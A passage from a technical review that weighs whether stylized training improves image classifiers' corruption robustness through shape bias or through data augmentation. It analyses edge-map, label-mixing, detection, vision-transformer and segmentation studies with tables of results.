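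These figures come from only 100 images, and as few as 36 of a network's answers match either cue. Rough 95% intervals for the ratio are 82% to 98% for the SIN network, 63% to 84% for E, and 46% to 77% for SE+IN. SIN's lead over E is therefore fairly secure, but the order of SIN, E-SIN and SE is uncertain. E's lead over SE+IN on the ratio is also uncertain, although its lead in shape answers (46 against 22) is large enough to trust. The counts can also change between runs. The paper gives 11 shape and 39 texture answers for the IN network, while the conference slides of Mummadi and colleagues give 15 and 34 for the same kind of network.

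The ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue, which make up almost two thirds of the SIN network's answers. Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, object that the ratio also favours networks trained on style-transferred pictures. Style transfer produced both the test images and most of the SIN network's training images. Replacing Mummadi and colleagues' ranking with one by ratio would therefore not settle the matter. It seems safest to rely on the comparisons where the measures agree.

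### Noise, blur and the choice of baseline

According to the slides, the IN network with an mCA of 64.69 had no style randomization, and with it the IN network scored 69.39. The E network's cue-conflict counts are identical to those of the version with style randomization, so 69.39 is the fairer comparison, and E scores about 7 points below IN instead of 3. If the SIN network also used style randomization, its advantage over IN shrinks from 13 points to 8. The case against shape is therefore stronger than it appears from the paper's table, and the benefit of stylized images may be smaller.

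Mummadi and colleagues also break down accuracy by type of corruption:

| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN, no style randomization | 50.4 | 57.8 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| IN, style randomization | 59.6 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 78.9 |
| SIN | 74.5 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 83.1 |
| E | 60.7 | 48.1 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| E-SIN | 72.0 | 58.3 | 73.5 | 80.7 |

These figures reproduce the overall mCA only if brightness counts as a digital corruption and not as weather.

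The E network is 10 points better than the plain IN network on noise and 10 points worse on blur. Compared with the IN network trained with style randomization, it is only 1 point better on noise and almost 15 points worse on blur. Most of the 10-point gain on noise therefore probably came from style randomization rather than the edge maps.

The E network's loss on blur makes sense if the network depends on thin, crisp contours, which blur smears. Geirhos and colleagues suspected something similar when their SIN network did poorly on blur. A defender of the shape explanation could reply that edge maps taught the network about sharp lines rather than an object's overall form, and that a network that used overall form would have coped with blur.

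Blur cannot account for the whole failure. Averaged over the other 11 corruptions, the E network scores 67.1, compared with 67.2 for the plain IN network and 71.8 for the IN network with style randomization. The extra reliance on shape therefore brought no benefit even where contours stay fairly sharp. The result is more mixed for E-SIN, which trails SIN by 6 points overall but by only 3 when blur is left out.

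### In-distribution styles and the blending sweep

The styles did not need to come from paintings. The I-SIN network, trained with styles from other photographs in the dataset, reached an mCA of 77.92, compared with 77.64 with paintings. For edge maps, mCA was 70.3 with styles from photographs and 71.81 with styles from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues treat these differences as minor, and they are small enough to be due to chance.

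This result makes it less likely that brushwork teaches a network to disregard noise, because photographs have no brushwork. The idea remains plausible only in a weaker form, in which any unfamiliar fine pattern has this effect, including patterns that style transfer itself may introduce. The result does not help to separate the shape and augmentation explanations, though, because in-distribution styles also push a network towards shape. If a teapot is given the surface of a camel, its texture is as poor a guide to its class as if it had been painted by Monet.

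The blended images give more information about natural content. Write *w* for the weight of the photograph in the blend:

$$I_{\text{SE+IN}}=(1-w)\,I_{\text{SE}}+w\,I_{\text{IN}}$$

Mummadi and colleagues used *w* = 0.5 in their main experiments. They also tried 12 other values from 0 (pure stylized edge maps) to 1 (pure photographs), and mCA dropped when *w* came close to either end. They infer that robustness needs a balance between natural image content and variation in style.

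The inference fits the augmentation explanation well, because that explanation requires images that are both varied and realistic. But the sweep measured only mCA, and it would have been more informative to measure shape bias at every value of *w* too. If shape bias fell steadily as the photograph's share grew, while robustness rose and then fell, that would be much stronger evidence than any single pair of networks can give.

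Mummadi and colleagues tested whether blending alone explains the gain in robustness, using two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Blending photographs with plain edge maps raised the mCA from 62.7 to 65.0 for DenseNet-121 and from 56.5 to 60.3 for MobileNetV2, while blending them with stylized edge maps raised it to 79.0 and 70.0. Most of the gain therefore comes from the styles. Shape decisions also rose with the styles, from 69 to 118 of 400 for DenseNet-121 and from 94 to 138 for MobileNetV2, so the comparison does not rule out shape bias as the cause.

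### Replications on other networks and more classes

Mummadi and colleagues repeated the core experiment with 200 classes, with batch normalization instead of group normalization, and with three other network designs. Each cell below gives the shape-decision count, then the mCA. The count is out of 880 cue-conflict images for the 200-class version and 400 for the others.

| Setting | IN | SIN | E | E-SIN | SE+IN |
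|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 200 classes | 90 / 35.8 | 273 / 52.4 | – | 337 / 47.7 | – |
| ResNet-18, batch normalization | 58 / 57.8 | 151 / 72.9 | 128 / 50.8 | 169 / 67.5 | 91 / 72.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 65 / 58.0 | 141 / 78.2 | 164 / 52.2 | 209 / 72.3 | 102 / 78.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55 / 62.7 | 154 / 80.3 | 167 / 60.2 | 219 / 77.7 | 118 / 79.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 / 56.5 | 189 / 72.2 | 160 / 56.0 | 212 / 69.0 | 138 / 70.0 |

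The finding that edge maps do not improve robustness replicates in all four settings with an E network. The E network makes 1.8 to 3 times as many shape decisions as the IN network, but its mCA is 0.5 to 7 points lower.

The claim that edge maps raise shape bias more than stylized images do is less reliable. The E network makes fewer shape decisions than SIN both with batch normalization (128 against 151) and with MobileNetV2 (160 against 189). The paper still describes the batch-normalization E network as more shape-biased than SIN, but only the patch-shuffle test supports this. On the 4 × 4 grid, the E network's accuracy was 39% against SIN's 48%, and lower accuracy on shuffled patches indicates more shape bias. The paper doesn't report the number of texture decisions for any of these networks, so readers can't calculate their shape-bias ratios.

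SE+IN's small lead over SIN did not replicate either. Its mCA is 0.1 to 2.2 points lower than SIN's in all four settings. As in the original results, though, SE+IN comes close to SIN with 60 to 77% as many shape decisions. The mCA gap is largest for MobileNetV2. Mummadi and colleagues suggest this is because a compact network benefits more from the stronger distortion in fully stylized photographs.

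E-SIN makes more shape decisions than SIN in all five settings but has a lower mCA in all five. The training schedules weaken this as evidence that additional shape bias is useless or harmful. The SIN network was trained on stylized photographs in both stages, while E-SIN was trained on them only in the second, with its first layer frozen after training on edge maps. Less exposure to varied styles could explain the lower robustness by itself. This would fit the augmentation explanation, but it means that the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape.

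### Tuning only the normalization parameters

In a separate experiment, Mummadi and colleagues tested whether a network trained on photographs lacks robust features or has them but makes little use of them. A normalization layer standardizes the feature maps, then multiplies each map by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. They froze all the filters of a trained network and retrained only these scales and shifts, for 50 epochs on one type of corruption at a time. They did the same with stylized images.

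| Network | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Frost | Pixelation | Stylized images | Shape decisions (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 61.3% | 43.0% | 66.6% | 78.5% | 42.0% | 63 |
| IN, tuned | 82.7% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 130 |
| E | 67.8% | 44.5% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 62.3% | 193 |
| E, tuned | 80.2% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 222 |

In the corruption columns, the network was tuned and tested on the same corruption. In the last two columns, it was tuned on stylized images. On Gaussian blur, tuning improved the IN network from 43.0% to 77.3% without changing its filters. Tuning on stylized images doubled its shape decisions and cut its texture decisions from 39 to 13 of 100.

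Mummadi and colleagues make clear that these scores are not comparable with ordinary robustness results, because the networks were trained on the test corruptions. They conclude that a network trained on photographs already has features that encode shape and features that resist corruption, but gives them little weight. If so, stylized training could work by giving more weight to existing features that remain informative when appearance changes, including some shape features, without having to teach the network to detect shapes.

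That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Scales and shifts throughout a network can change what its later layers compute, so a large gain does not prove that the useful features already existed in finished form. Tuning the scales and shifts of a network with random filters would be a helpful control. If accuracy stayed low, more of the gain could be attributed to the trained filters.

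Perhaps more telling, the tuned E network is worse than the tuned IN network on all four corruptions, by 2.5 points on speckle noise, almost 6 on blur, 7 on frost and 12 on pixelation. The features the E network learned from edge maps made it better at recognizing shapes in cue-conflict images, but they were less useful than the IN network's features on corrupted photographs, even after it had adapted to the corruption.

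Mummadi and colleagues did not report shape decisions for the networks tuned on corruptions. A network tuned on blur became far more robust to blur, and its answers on cue-conflict images would have shown whether its shape bias also rose.

### Are edge maps too far from natural images?

The most serious objection to the experiment is that edge maps are too unnatural for a network to learn useful shape features from them. A two-valued edge map loses faint contours and all the shading that shows three-dimensional form. It also contains no irrelevant texture, so the network never has to distinguish an object's outline from the texture on its surface. Edge maps had to be given a weight of 0.01, which suggests that what a network learns from them combines poorly with what it learns from photographs.

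Several results from Mummadi and colleagues count against the objection in its simplest form. The E network classified 78% of edge maps correctly, compared with 19% for IN and 49% for SIN. Familiarity with edge maps could explain that result, but the improvement also carried over to other kinds of images. The E network gave many more shape answers than IN on cue-conflict images, which look nothing like line drawings, and it classified 62% of stylized images correctly, compared with 42% for IN. Its training images included no paintings, although style randomization on photographs may have contributed to that gain.

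Under the more cautious shape explanation, robustness depends on being able to use shape once texture becomes unreliable. The E network was better at this than IN by every available measure, but it was no better on corrupted photographs.

Training on unnatural images could also have done some damage that hid a benefit from shape. Clean accuracy of about 87% is evidence against general damage, as are the results of a variant that trained on edge maps in the first stage and only on photographs in the second. With DenseNet-121, this variant made 164 shape decisions against IN's 55 and had almost the same mCA, 62.4 against 62.7. With MobileNetV2, it made 148 against 90, and the mCA was the same to within 0.1. However, both variants kept the frozen first layer. In the ResNet-18 network, that layer had learned colourless edge filters from images without noise or shading, which may be poorly suited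 to corrupted photographs. Retraining with the first layer unfrozen would show how much this matters, though it would also reduce shape bias somewhat.

More recent work suggests that the type of edge information matters. Kihara and colleagues trained a teacher network on edge maps of all of ImageNet, made with the classical Canny detector. They then trained a student network only on ordinary photographs, using both the correct labels and the teacher's predictions as targets. The student's accuracy on hand-drawn and similar sketches rose from 23.7% to 27.9%, but its shape bias rose only from 21% to 27%. Fine-grained noise reduced its accuracy by 35.5 points, compared with 29.6 for a network without a teacher. A network trained on SIN+IN had a shape bias of 43% and lost only about 10 points.

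These results partly support the objection, because Canny edge maps did little to teach a preference for shape. For the same reason, they cannot show what a large rise in shape bias would have done. The same study got better results with a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. That teacher's student had a shape bias of 38% and lost only 12 points under fine-grained noise, so at least one edge-like signal improves both shape bias and robustness to this noise.

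Even that case is ambiguous. Kihara and colleagues also made an artificial substitute for event recordings by subtracting one slightly altered copy of a photograph from another. A student of a teacher trained on these images lost only about 11 points under the same noise but was less accurate than the baseline on sketches, so resisting fine-grained noise evidently does not require better shape recognition. The event-camera student kept more of its accuracy than the baseline under JPEG compression but less under severe pixelation, which breaks up contours.

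Edge maps can also accompany a large gain in robustness if the training images contain natural texture too. Tripathi and colleagues laid the edge map of one photograph over a different photograph that they had cut into four pieces and shuffled. The combined picture kept the label of the edge map, so the network had to find an object's contours among irrelevant textures and stray edges. The edge map was usually faint, with a random weight that averaged 20%. Half of each training batch was these pictures and half was ordinary photographs. For ResNet-50, mCE fell from 75.0 to 58.5 and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4% to 77.1%.

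Tripathi and colleagues credit the gain to better encoding of shape. Their network did classify more edge maps correctly, 36% against 14%, but its accuracy on cue-conflict images rose only from 18% to 21%. Their method also greatly changes the appearance of the training images, since any edge map can be combined with any shuffled photograph at any strength. As with Stylized-ImageNet, the gain could therefore come from shape bias or from data augmentation. If anything, the result agrees with the SE+IN result, in which networks trained on edges were highly robust once the images also had natural content and a varied appearance.

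The objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Mummadi and colleagues showed that one substantial kind of shape bias, learned from bare contours, does not make a network robust to common corruptions, which leaves open whether another kind could. Their experiments also lack a case in which varied styles improved robustness without increasing shape bias, because every network with stylized inputs or style randomization for which they report cue-conflict answers was more shape-biased than the plain baseline. One can get closer to such a case by keeping the stylized images but changing the labels so that the network no longer has to rely on shape.

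## Keeping the stylized images and changing their labels

Every comparison in the edge-map experiments changed both the training images and the shape bias. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, introduced a way to hold the images constant. They gave each training photograph the texture of another, so the image combined the shape of one class with the texture of a second, and they varied which class they used as the label. Two networks can then train on the same kind of stylized image while one learns to follow the shape and the other the texture.

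Li and colleagues wanted to build a better classifier, not to settle why stylized training works. Their paper, posted in 2020 and presented at ICLR 2021, reports a large gain on ImageNet-C for labels that mix the two classes. It doesn't report separate ImageNet-C scores for shape labels and texture labels, which is the comparison that bears most directly on the dispute.

### Shape labels, texture labels and mixtures

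To make a stylized image, Li and colleagues drew two photographs at random from the training set. One supplied the shape and the other the texture, and AdaIN combined them. The label was

$$\tilde{y}=\gamma\,y_s+(1-\gamma)\,y_t$$

Here *y*ₛ and *y*ₜ are the labels of the shape source and the texture source, each a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The combined label is the same as *y*ₛ when γ = 1 and the same as *y*ₜ when γ = 0. Li and colleagues used γ = 0.8 for their main networks, which they chose by trying different values on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

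One of their examples has the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon. A shape label calls it a chimpanzee, a texture label calls it a lemon, and the mixed label is 0.8 chimpanzee and 0.2 lemon. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the network's penalty under the mixed label is

$$L=-0.8\ln p_{\text{chimpanzee}}-0.2\ln p_{\text{lemon}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to a class. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the network answers 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. If it answers 99% chimpanzee and 0.5% lemon, the penalty is 1.07, although under a pure shape label the same answer would cost only 0.01. Mixed labels thus reward a network for recognizing both cues.

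Paintings could not be used as the style source here, because a painting's texture does not belong to any ImageNet class. Switching from paintings to photographs probably matters little for robustness, since Mummadi and colleagues got about the same mCA with styles from either.

### Separate normalization for stylized images

Batch normalization shifts and scales each feature map using its mean and standard deviation over the current training batch. This causes trouble when a batch contains two very different kinds of image. Suppose a filter's responses average 2 on photographs and 6 on stylized images. If the batch has equal numbers of each, the mean is 4, and subtracting it centres the responses to photographs on −2 and those to stylized images on 2, when both should be centred on 0.

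Li and colleagues avoided this by giving each network two sets of normalization layers. Photographs went through the main set and stylized images through an auxiliary set, but the same filters processed both. At test time every image went through the main set.

The tested network therefore keeps nothing the auxiliary layers learned, so the stylized images can affect it only through the shared weights. Mummadi and colleagues doubled a network's shape decisions by retuning only its normalization layers, so the auxiliary layers may absorb part of any shift towards shape or texture. Two networks trained with opposite labels could then behave more alike than their labels suggest.

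### ImageNet-C results with mixed labels

Mixed labels reduced the mCE of all three networks that Li and colleagues tested. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet roughly doubled:

| Network | mCE, ordinary training | mCE, mixed labels | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy, ordinary training | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 67.5 | 7.4% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 9.9% | 22.0% |
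| ResNet-152 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 11.3% | 22.4% |

The 7.5-point gain for ResNet-50 is almost the same as the 7.4 points that Geirhos and colleagues got from SIN+IN training. Li and colleagues compare their network with two that use other augmentations, but the only network they include from the 2018 experiment is SIN, whose mCE was 77.3. This comparison overstates their method's advantage over earlier stylized training. The SIN+IN network is the closer match, because it was also trained on stylized images and photographs together.

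The results on stylized images fit poorly with the cautious shape explanation, in which robustness depends on being able to use shape when texture is unreliable. The mixed-label ResNet-50 classifies 17.4% of Stylized-ImageNet correctly, against 56.2% for the SIN network. In Gavrikov and Keuper's test with 16 categories, the SIN+IN network was as accurate on stylized images as the SIN network. The mixed-label network gained as much corruption robustness as SIN+IN but was far worse on heavily stylized pictures. However, the stylized test images passed through normalization layers fitted to photographs, so 17.4% may understate how well the network recognizes shapes.

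Networks that train on photographs and stylized images see twice as many images per epoch as an ordinary network. To check whether the extra training explained their gains, Li and colleagues also trained ordinary networks for twice as many epochs. The table gives top-1 accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Ordinary training | Doubled training | Shape labels | Texture labels | Mixed labels |
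|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Doubled training helped only ResNet-152, and by less than half as much as mixed labels did. Li and colleagues ran the same check on semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Doubled training raised the score by 0.2 points and mixed labels by 1.1. They did not report ImageNet-C scores for the doubled schedule. Doubled training did not improve ResNet-50's clean accuracy, so it seems unlikely to account for 7.5 points of mCE, but the control does not establish this.

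### The unreported comparison

The shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks would have made a much better controlled comparison than the SIN and IN networks of 2018, because they differ in clean accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points rather than 16.

The labels also changed what the networks learned. Li and colleagues tested the networks on sketches and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They then retrained only the final layer on two texture datasets to see how much texture information the earlier layers carried.

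| Test set | Ordinary training | Texture labels | Shape labels | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.8 | 24.3 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| Flickr Material | 74.6 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| Kylberg Texture | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

Kylberg Texture is too easy to be informative. On sketches and renditions, stylized images raised accuracy by about 4 points with shape labels but only half a point with texture labels, so most of the gain depended on the label. Mixed labels did as well as shape labels, so the mixed-label network had become both better at recognizing shapes and more robust to corruption. Its lower mCE could therefore be explained by either shape bias or data augmentation.

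If both single-label ResNet-50s had scored about 68 in the same comparison on ImageNet-C, well below the 75.0 of ordinary training, the shape explanation would have failed, at least for this version of stylized training. If the shape-labelled network had scored 68 and the texture-labelled one 75, the shape explanation would have passed a real test. The augmentation explanation would also have remained possible, since texture labels work against the usual effect of augmentation. If both had scored about 75, the comparison would have shown only that neither labelling helps.

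Even equal scores might not distinguish the two explanations. The two networks differ by less than 4 points on sketches, and Li and colleagues did not report their shape bias on cue-conflict images. If the labels barely changed shape bias, we would expect equal robustness under either explanation.

The single-label networks contribute to one ImageNet-C result, from an ensemble that Li and colleagues tested as an alternative to mixed labels. It combined a shape-labelled and a texture-labelled ResNet-50 and had an mCE of 68.6, against 67.5 for the mixed-label network. Combining two networks usually improves accuracy by itself, so this result doesn't show that both members were robust. On clean photographs, the ensemble scored 77.2%, a full point above its better member. An mCE of 68.6 could come from two moderately robust networks or from one robust network and one ordinary one. An ensemble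 of two ordinary ResNet-50s would have shown how much of the improvement came from combining networks.

Li and colleagues also varied γ from 0 to 1, which gradually shifts the labels from texture to shape. Clean accuracy rose to 77.0% at γ = 0.7 and then fell. They report only clean accuracy for this sweep. The mCE at each value would have shown whether robustness keeps rising as the label moves towards shape, peaks at a mixture, or hardly changes.

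### A later comparison with different training images

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared a shape-biased and a texture-biased ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions, using 64 animal and 64 artifact classes from ImageNet. To train the shape-biased network, they replaced each image half the time with an edge map or a map of its least repetitive regions. To train the texture-biased network, they replaced each image half the time with a patch-shuffled copy.

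The shape-biased network had a mean corruption accuracy of 45.6%, compared with 41.3% for the texture-biased network. It was 9 to 11 points better on noise and 11 to 13 points better on snow, frost and fog. The texture-biased network was better on elastic distortion and all four blurs, though only by 0.3 points on defocus blur. Qiu and colleagues argue that blur and elastic distortion change an object's shape more than its texture. They also note that these corruptions look more like the texture-biased network's training images, an explanation that does not depend on shape.

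On average, this result somewhat supports the shape explanation, but the two networks trained on different images, so it cannot replace the test that Li and colleagues' design allows. The comparison also includes no ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether the shape-biased network gained robustness or the texture-biased one lost it. The shape-biased network led by 6 points on brightness, a mild corruption, which suggests that it may simply have been the better classifier.

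The more useful cue under corruption also depends on the object. Qiu and colleagues trained other networks to classify images from shape features alone or texture features alone. On corrupted images of man-made objects, shape features gave 34% accuracy and texture features 19%. On corrupted images of animals, texture features did slightly better than shape features, with 28% accuracy against 25%. An average over ImageNet, which has hundreds of animal classes, could therefore hide opposite effects of shape labels on different objects.

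### Label mixing, weaker stylization and fresh images

Mixed labels might improve robustness for a reason unrelated to shape or style. They regularize a network by discouraging extreme confidence, which can help on unfamiliar images generally. Label mixing had some effect of its own, since mixed labels gave 0.7 to 1.2 points more clean accuracy than shape labels on the same kind of images.

Li and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Mixup, which blends two photographs pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on the 128 classes, Mixup reduced mCE from 79.2 to 71.0 without any style transfer. With CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and also mixes the labels, mCE was 79.8. Mixing labels is evidently not enough by itself to reduce mCE, and Mixup's benefit probably comes partly from how it alters the images.

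Li and colleagues also added their stylized images to the training of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50. This training already used CutMix, and adding the stylized images lowered mCE by another 5.9 points. Because CutMix already mixes labels, label mixing is unlikely to explain most of the gain from their method. One could check this by keeping the stylized images and the weight of 0.8 on the shape class, but giving the other 0.2 to a random class. If mCE stayed near 67.5, the texture part of the label would not matter.

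Stylization was also weaker than in the 2018 experiment, with a coefficient α of 0.5 instead of 1. In the earlier numerical example, full stylization changed a filter response of 4 to 11, and half strength would change it to 7.5. Much of the photograph's texture therefore remains, so the network can still predict the "shape" label, which is the content image's label, partly from texture. The images also stay closer to natural photographs, which Mummadi and colleagues consider important for robustness. Both points support augmentation as the source of the gain, although Li and colleagues did not report mCE at other strengths.

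Finally, they generated new stylized images throughout training, explicitly to make the training samples more diverse. Geirhos and colleagues had stylized each photograph only once. With 1.2 million photographs, more than a trillion pairs are possible, so the same pair will almost never appear twice. If the augmentation explanation is right, this variety should improve robustness, but it could also strengthen reliance on shape. Comparing training on a fixed set of stylized images with training on new ones, each done once with shape labels and once with texture labels, would help separate the two effects.

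## Stylized training beyond convolutional classifiers

Most of the experiments so far used CNNs that give one label to a whole photograph. Researchers have also used stylized images to train networks that locate objects and vision transformers, which usually rely less on texture than CNNs. Few of these studies measured both shape bias and robustness. In the most informative one, a 2025 study of semantic segmentation, a CNN became more robust as the number of styles per image grew. A transformer was most robust with few styles, which also gave it the highest shape bias.

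### Object detection

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO (everyday scenes) and Cityscapes (street scenes). They trained Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on the original images, on stylized copies, or on both. The table gives average precision on clean and then on corrupted images (higher is better).

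| Training images | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylized | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

As in the 2018 classification results, training on both original and stylized images gave the best scores under corruption, and training on stylized images alone greatly reduced clean performance. Combined training also helped in realistic conditions, raising the Cityscapes score in the densest simulated fog from 18.7 to 26.2. For detectors trained on daytime driving scenes, it raised the night-time score from 21.5 to 22.5.

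Several of the 2018 researchers also worked on this study. This time they presented stylization as "a simple data augmentation trick", though they still expected it to reduce the focus on texture. The main comparison includes no measure of shape bias, so it fits both explanations.

Michaelis and colleagues built detectors on the four networks from the 2018 experiment and trained them on ordinary photographs. On corrupted PASCAL VOC images, the Shape-ResNet detector scored 48.9 and the IN detector 45.7, although their scores on clean images were almost equal (79.0 and 78.9). Shape-ResNet has about the same shape bias as the IN network, so this is further evidence that some robustness from stylized training remains after the shape bias is gone. However, the gain on COCO was only 0.7 points, and detection training may have changed the shape bias of both networks.

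### Vision transformers trained on Stylized-ImageNet

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch's list using information from all the others, however far apart the patches are. An extra list, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and the model uses it to produce the answer.

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues trained two transformers, DeiT-S and DeiT-T, on Stylized-ImageNet alone. DeiT-S is about the size of ResNet-50, and DeiT-T is about a fifth of that size. Ordinary DeiTs were already more shape-biased than CNNs of similar size, and stylized training brought DeiT-S's shape bias close to that of humans.

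Naseer and colleagues also tried distillation, or training with a teacher network. They added a shape token alongside the class token and trained the shape token to imitate the SIN-trained ResNet-50 from the 2018 experiment. Each token can classify an image, so one network has two sets of scores.

| Network | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T, SIN | 87% | 40.5% | 94.4 |
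| DeiT-S, SIN | 93% | 52.5% | 84.0 |
| DeiT-T, distilled, class token | 35% | 71.8% | not reported |
| DeiT-T, distilled, shape token | 44% | 63.4% | not reported |
| DeiT-S, distilled, class token | 39% | 75.3% | not reported |
| DeiT-S, distilled, shape token | 47% | 67.7% | not reported |

The ordinary DeiT-T and DeiT-S had mCEs of 71.1 and 54.6, far better than the SIN versions' 94.4 and 84.0. Naseer and colleagues concluded that training for a higher shape bias makes both CNNs and transformers more vulnerable to corruptions.

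The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two groups of DeiTs had different augmentation. The ordinary networks had the heavy augmentation that is standard for this design. Naseer and colleagues found that applying it to stylized images distorted shapes and made training unstable, so they trained the SIN networks without augmentation, label smoothing or Mixup. They did not train a DeiT on ordinary photographs without these. The 29-point gap for DeiT-S therefore reflects both the missing augmentation and the switch to stylized images, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

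The missing augmentation probably matters a lot, because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than CNNs and need strong augmentation to train well on a dataset of ImageNet's size. The SIN networks' low clean accuracy also worsens their mCE. The result shows that a shape bias of 93% is not enough for a good mCE, but it doesn't establish that shape bias was harmful. A fairer test would train a DeiT on stylized and ordinary images together, with the usual augmentations on the ordinary ones.

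ImageNet-C scores for the distilled networks would have been more informative. The two tokens of distilled DeiT-S use the same patches and most of the same weights, but their shape bias differs by 8 points. If the shape token lost a smaller share of its accuracy under corruption than the class token, that would support the shape explanation, because both tokens were trained on the same images.

### StyleAug and the consistency loss

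*How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Semedo and colleagues, 2021) measured both shape bias and corruption robustness, and compared stylization with other augmentations under the same training schedule. Its method, StyleAug, uses AdaIN to give a photograph the style of another photograph from the same training batch, then blends the result with the original in roughly equal parts. This resembles the mixtures of natural content and varied style that worked well for Mummadi and colleagues.

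They trained a ResNet-50 and a similarly sized transformer, ViT-S, from scratch on ImageNet. For each they varied two things. One was the augmentation: cropping, shifting, colour changes, StyleAug, and several stronger methods, including RandAugment and AugMix, which apply random combinations of simple image operations. They removed operations that overlapped with the ImageNet-C corruptions. The other was whether training included a consistency loss, which penalizes a network for giving different answers to an image *x* and two altered copies of it:

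$$L=L_{\text{class}}(x)+12\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m)+\text{KL}(p_2\,\|\,m)\big]$$

*p*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and the two copies, *m* is their average, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the network assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog for the original and one copy, but 30% to cat and 70% to dog for the other copy. The consistency term is then about 2.3, while the ordinary classification loss for a cat is only about 0.1. The network can lower the consistency term only by assigning similar probabilities to the original and both copies, so with StyleAug it learns directly to ignore changes of colour and texture.

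For ViT-S, StyleAug with the consistency loss gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, and StyleAug also gave the highest shape bias and clean accuracy. Adding the consistency loss to any of the augmentations raised shape bias and often raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 5 points. Shape bias and data augmentation can each explain this, and better classification in general may explain part of it.

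With ResNet-50, StyleAug again gave the highest shape bias, but RandAugment and AugMix gave the highest corruption accuracy. This alone does not refute the shape explanation, but the effect of the consistency loss is harder to reconcile with it. The loss tended to increase the CNN's shape bias with the different augmentations, but it raised corruption accuracy with some and lowered it with others. Umakantha and colleagues do not mention repeating the training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

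### Several styles in one image

Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, varied the number of styles within each training image for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct answer assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over classes, given here in percent.

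Hamscher and colleagues divided each image into regions by scattering *n* random points over it and assigning each pixel to the nearest point. These regions, called Voronoi cells, have straight edges that don't follow the outlines of objects, so a border may run through a car. They then used AdaIN to give each cell, with probability *p*, the style of a different painting. With *n* = 1, any style applied covers the whole image, as in Stylized-ImageNet. With *n* = 16 and *p* = 0.25, about four cells are stylized and twelve are unchanged.

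They trained two networks from scratch on Cityscapes: DeepLabV3+, a CNN built on ResNet-50, and SegFormer, a transformer. Each configuration had three training runs.

#### Measuring shape bias and robustness in segmentation

A cue-conflict image has one shape label and one texture label, which does not suit a street scene with dozens of objects. The study instead used a measure from Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, which tests a network on two altered versions of the same images. One version removes most texture by edge-enhancing diffusion, a process that spreads colour along edges but barely across them, so surfaces become smooth and outlines remain. The other removes most shape by filling Voronoi cells with random pieces of the image and rearranging the labels to match. The shape bias is

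$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{Q_S/S}{Q_S/S+Q_T/T}$$

where *Q*ₛ is the mIoU on the smoothed images and *Q*ₜ is the mIoU on the shuffled ones. The constants *S* = 25.99 and *T* = 36.43 are average scores from a set of other segmentation networks, and they put the two tests on a common scale. The CNN trained on ordinary images scored 19.90 on smoothed images and 29.83 on shuffled ones. The ratios are 0.77 and 0.82, which gives a shape bias of 0.48.

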